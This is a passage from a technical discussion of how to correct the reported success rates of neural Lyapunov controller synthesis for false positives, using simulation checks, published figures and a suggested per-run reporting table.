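| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Lu and colleagues plot V along trajectories from ten random starts for a spacecraft and a planar quadrotor. This illustrates the result, but if 1 per cent of starts led to failure, a sample of ten would usually include none of them.

Undetected false positives can have a large effect on the corrected rate. Suppose that every false positive in the hypothetical example fails from 1 per cent of starts, and that the researcher ran 100 trajectories per pair. Finding six false positives then suggests a true total of nine or ten, which would lower the rate from 68 to about 61 per cent. In practice the researcher can't make this adjustment, because the share of failing starts differs from pair to pair and is unknown for the undetected false positives.

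Extra trajectories don't help if they all share the same flaw. Even 500 runs can miss instability if they all stop too early. *Evaluating Model Checking Approaches to Verify Stability of Control Systems in Simulink* (2015) used a testing program that searches for simulated runs that violate a stated property, with up to 100 tests per search. The paper warns that an unstable system can pass if the starting values and time interval produce a trajectory that appears to converge.

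The corrected rate still includes lucky acceptances, in which the controller converges but the accepted certificate is invalid. The 68 per cent figure is an upper limit on the share of runs with a working controller and an accepted certificate. The share with a valid certificate, which matters to anyone who needs a formal guarantee, may be much lower.

This correction assumes that the counted failures are real. A failure that disappears with finer integration steps or a longer simulation should not be counted in F, because it could make the corrected success rate too low.

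### Rejected runs whose controllers work

In the hypothetical example, seven of the ten rejected controllers converge from every start tested. Adding them to the 34 gives 41/50, or 82 per cent, which is higher than the uncorrected rate. That figure estimates how often training produces a controller that seems to work, whereas the corrected rate counts only those that also have an accepted proof. The two rates can differ widely. With only the first training stage, Li and colleagues' cartpole runs score 100 per cent in simulation and 0 per cent with the verifier. A paper should report the seven rejected controllers that converge, but separately from the corrected rate.

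Some rejected runs also have a valid certificate, as in the seven tests that Hsieh and colleagues' black-box method left unproved. They marked these tests with an asterisk and kept the original outcome, so readers can see that the method proved 21 of the 28 candidates and that the other seven were sound. A second proof is also much stronger evidence than a set of converging trajectories.

Wei and colleagues' timings show how much a verifier's speed alone can affect the success rate. Their own verifier accepted every pair, but dReal timed out after an hour on two of four pendulum trials and on three of four trials for a system with three state variables. If they had used dReal instead, with that limit, the success rates would have been at most 50 per cent for the pendulum and 25 per cent for the other system.

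Time-outs should therefore not share a column with counterexamples, which can be checked. *DSValidator* (2016) checks counterexamples for digital controllers by replaying them in simulation. It took less than a second in total to reproduce 158 of the 159 counterexamples that a verifier had found for a quadrotor's attitude controllers, including all 54 that concerned stability. The exception was one of 27 reported limit cycles, which are oscillations that never die out.

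A Lyapunov counterexample is a state rather than a trajectory, so it needs two separate checks. Computing V and its rate of change at that state with high precision shows whether the certificate really fails there. Simulating the system from the same state shows whether the controller fails too.

### What the published figures allow

Lu and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues' method produced 82 accepted pairs in 150 runs on the pendulum, or 54.67 per cent, but they did not count how many of the 82 were "fake". If f of them are false positives, the corrected rate is (82 − f)/150, which could be anything from 0 to 54.7 per cent. Ten false positives would lower it to 48 per cent, and 25 would lower it to 38 per cent.

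The certified areas reported in the paper may narrow the range a little. They average 6.84 across the successful runs, with a standard deviation of 2.86. If each fake entered that average as zero, because no contour of V closes around the target, at most 12 of the 82 can be fakes, since more zeros would have made the standard deviation larger. But Lu and colleagues don't say how they treated such cases, and may have left them out. The calculation also doesn't cover controllers that fail inside the excluded ball, because their V can have a large closed contour around the target.

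The paper's main comparison on the pendulum probably holds whether or not simulated failures are counted. Without the shaping term, Lu and colleagues' own method had 135 accepted pairs. Even if all 82 of the pairs from Chang and colleagues' method were good, at least 54 of the 135 would have to be false for that method to come out ahead.

The ranking is much less secure on the vehicle. Without the shaping term, the tanh controller with an excluded ball beat the main method by 90 accepted pairs to 50. The order would reverse if 41 of the 90 were false positives and none of the 50 were. With the shaping term, the counts are 88 and 87, so two false positives among the 88 and none among the 87 would be enough. The tanh controller cannot fully stabilise the vehicle, so many or all of its runs might fail a simulation that requires the vehicle to reach its target. Perhaps none would fail if the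 claim is only that the vehicle gets inside the ball.

Literature searches up to December 2026 turned up no synthesis paper that simulates its accepted pairs, counts the failures against its success rate and reports how many there were. One may exist. Some related work comes close:

- Kim and colleagues simulated the 11 of 100 industrial control programs that had passed every formal check. Subtracting the one that misread its gripper sensor would lower the rate from 11 to 10 per cent, but these programs have no Lyapunov functions.
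- Cao and colleagues' stricter recheck of earlier programs' certificates lowered the acceptance rate on 51 problems from 37 to 22 per cent. It relied on proofs and not on simulation, so it doesn't show how many controllers fail.
- *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (2026) rebuilds the inequalities behind saved certificates and tests them again. The second check accepted all 18 certified cases and none of 36 cases that it should reject, some of which failed by a margin of only 0.001. The researchers chose those 36 to test the checker, so the result doesn't estimate how often ordinary training runs produce false positives.

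### What to record for each run

Readers need the settings behind a corrected success rate to interpret it, because these can vary from run to run. Cao and colleagues' problem list is a good model for reporting the verification settings. For a pendulum controller that Zhou and colleagues trained, it gives the equations with every constant, the controller's formula, the region of the original check (distances from 0.4 to 4 from upright), the type of guarantee and the solver. Readers couldn't tell from a success rate alone that the check excluded a radius of 0.4, which corresponds to 23 degrees of tilt.

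The entries below describe one hypothetical run and add the simulation half.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Seed 17; mass 0.15, length 0.5, torque up to 6 |
| Verdict | Accepted by dReal after 212 seconds; limit 600 seconds |
| Claim | Every start with V ≤ 0.8 reaches the excluded ball |
| Excluded region | Ball of radius 0.1 around upright |
| Tolerance | No violations allowed; solver precision 0.001 |
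| Simulated system | Equations written separately from the verifier's code; input updated every 0.01 seconds |
| Starts | 500, drawn evenly from V ≤ 0.8 after training ended |
| Integration | Adaptive steps, relative tolerance 10⁻¹⁰, 60 seconds |
| Convergence rule | Within 0.05 of upright throughout the last two seconds |
| Failing starts | 3 of 500: their coordinates, final states and values of V over time |
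| Repeat of failures | All 3 fail again with a tolerance of 10⁻¹² and 300 seconds |

The verdict should distinguish a counterexample from a time-out, and a counterexample should come with its coordinates. Rejected runs need the simulation entries too, because nobody can fill in the second row of the hypothetical table of 50 runs without them. If the verdict comes from gradient search, the tolerance entry should also include the share of searches that is allowed to end in a violation, such as the 1 per cent that *Neural-NPV Control* suggests.

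In this example, whether the run is a false positive depends on the final states. If the three trajectories ended at a distance of 0.07 from upright, they failed the convergence rule but did not contradict the certificate's claim. If they ended with the pendulum hanging down, the certificate is wrong.

The trained networks should be released with the record. Wang and Fazlyab released theirs, which allowed Li and colleagues to show that earlier controllers gave the wrong input at the target. With the networks and the coordinates of three failing starting points, another researcher can repeat the failures in seconds and recalculate the success rate under a stricter convergence rule without retraining.
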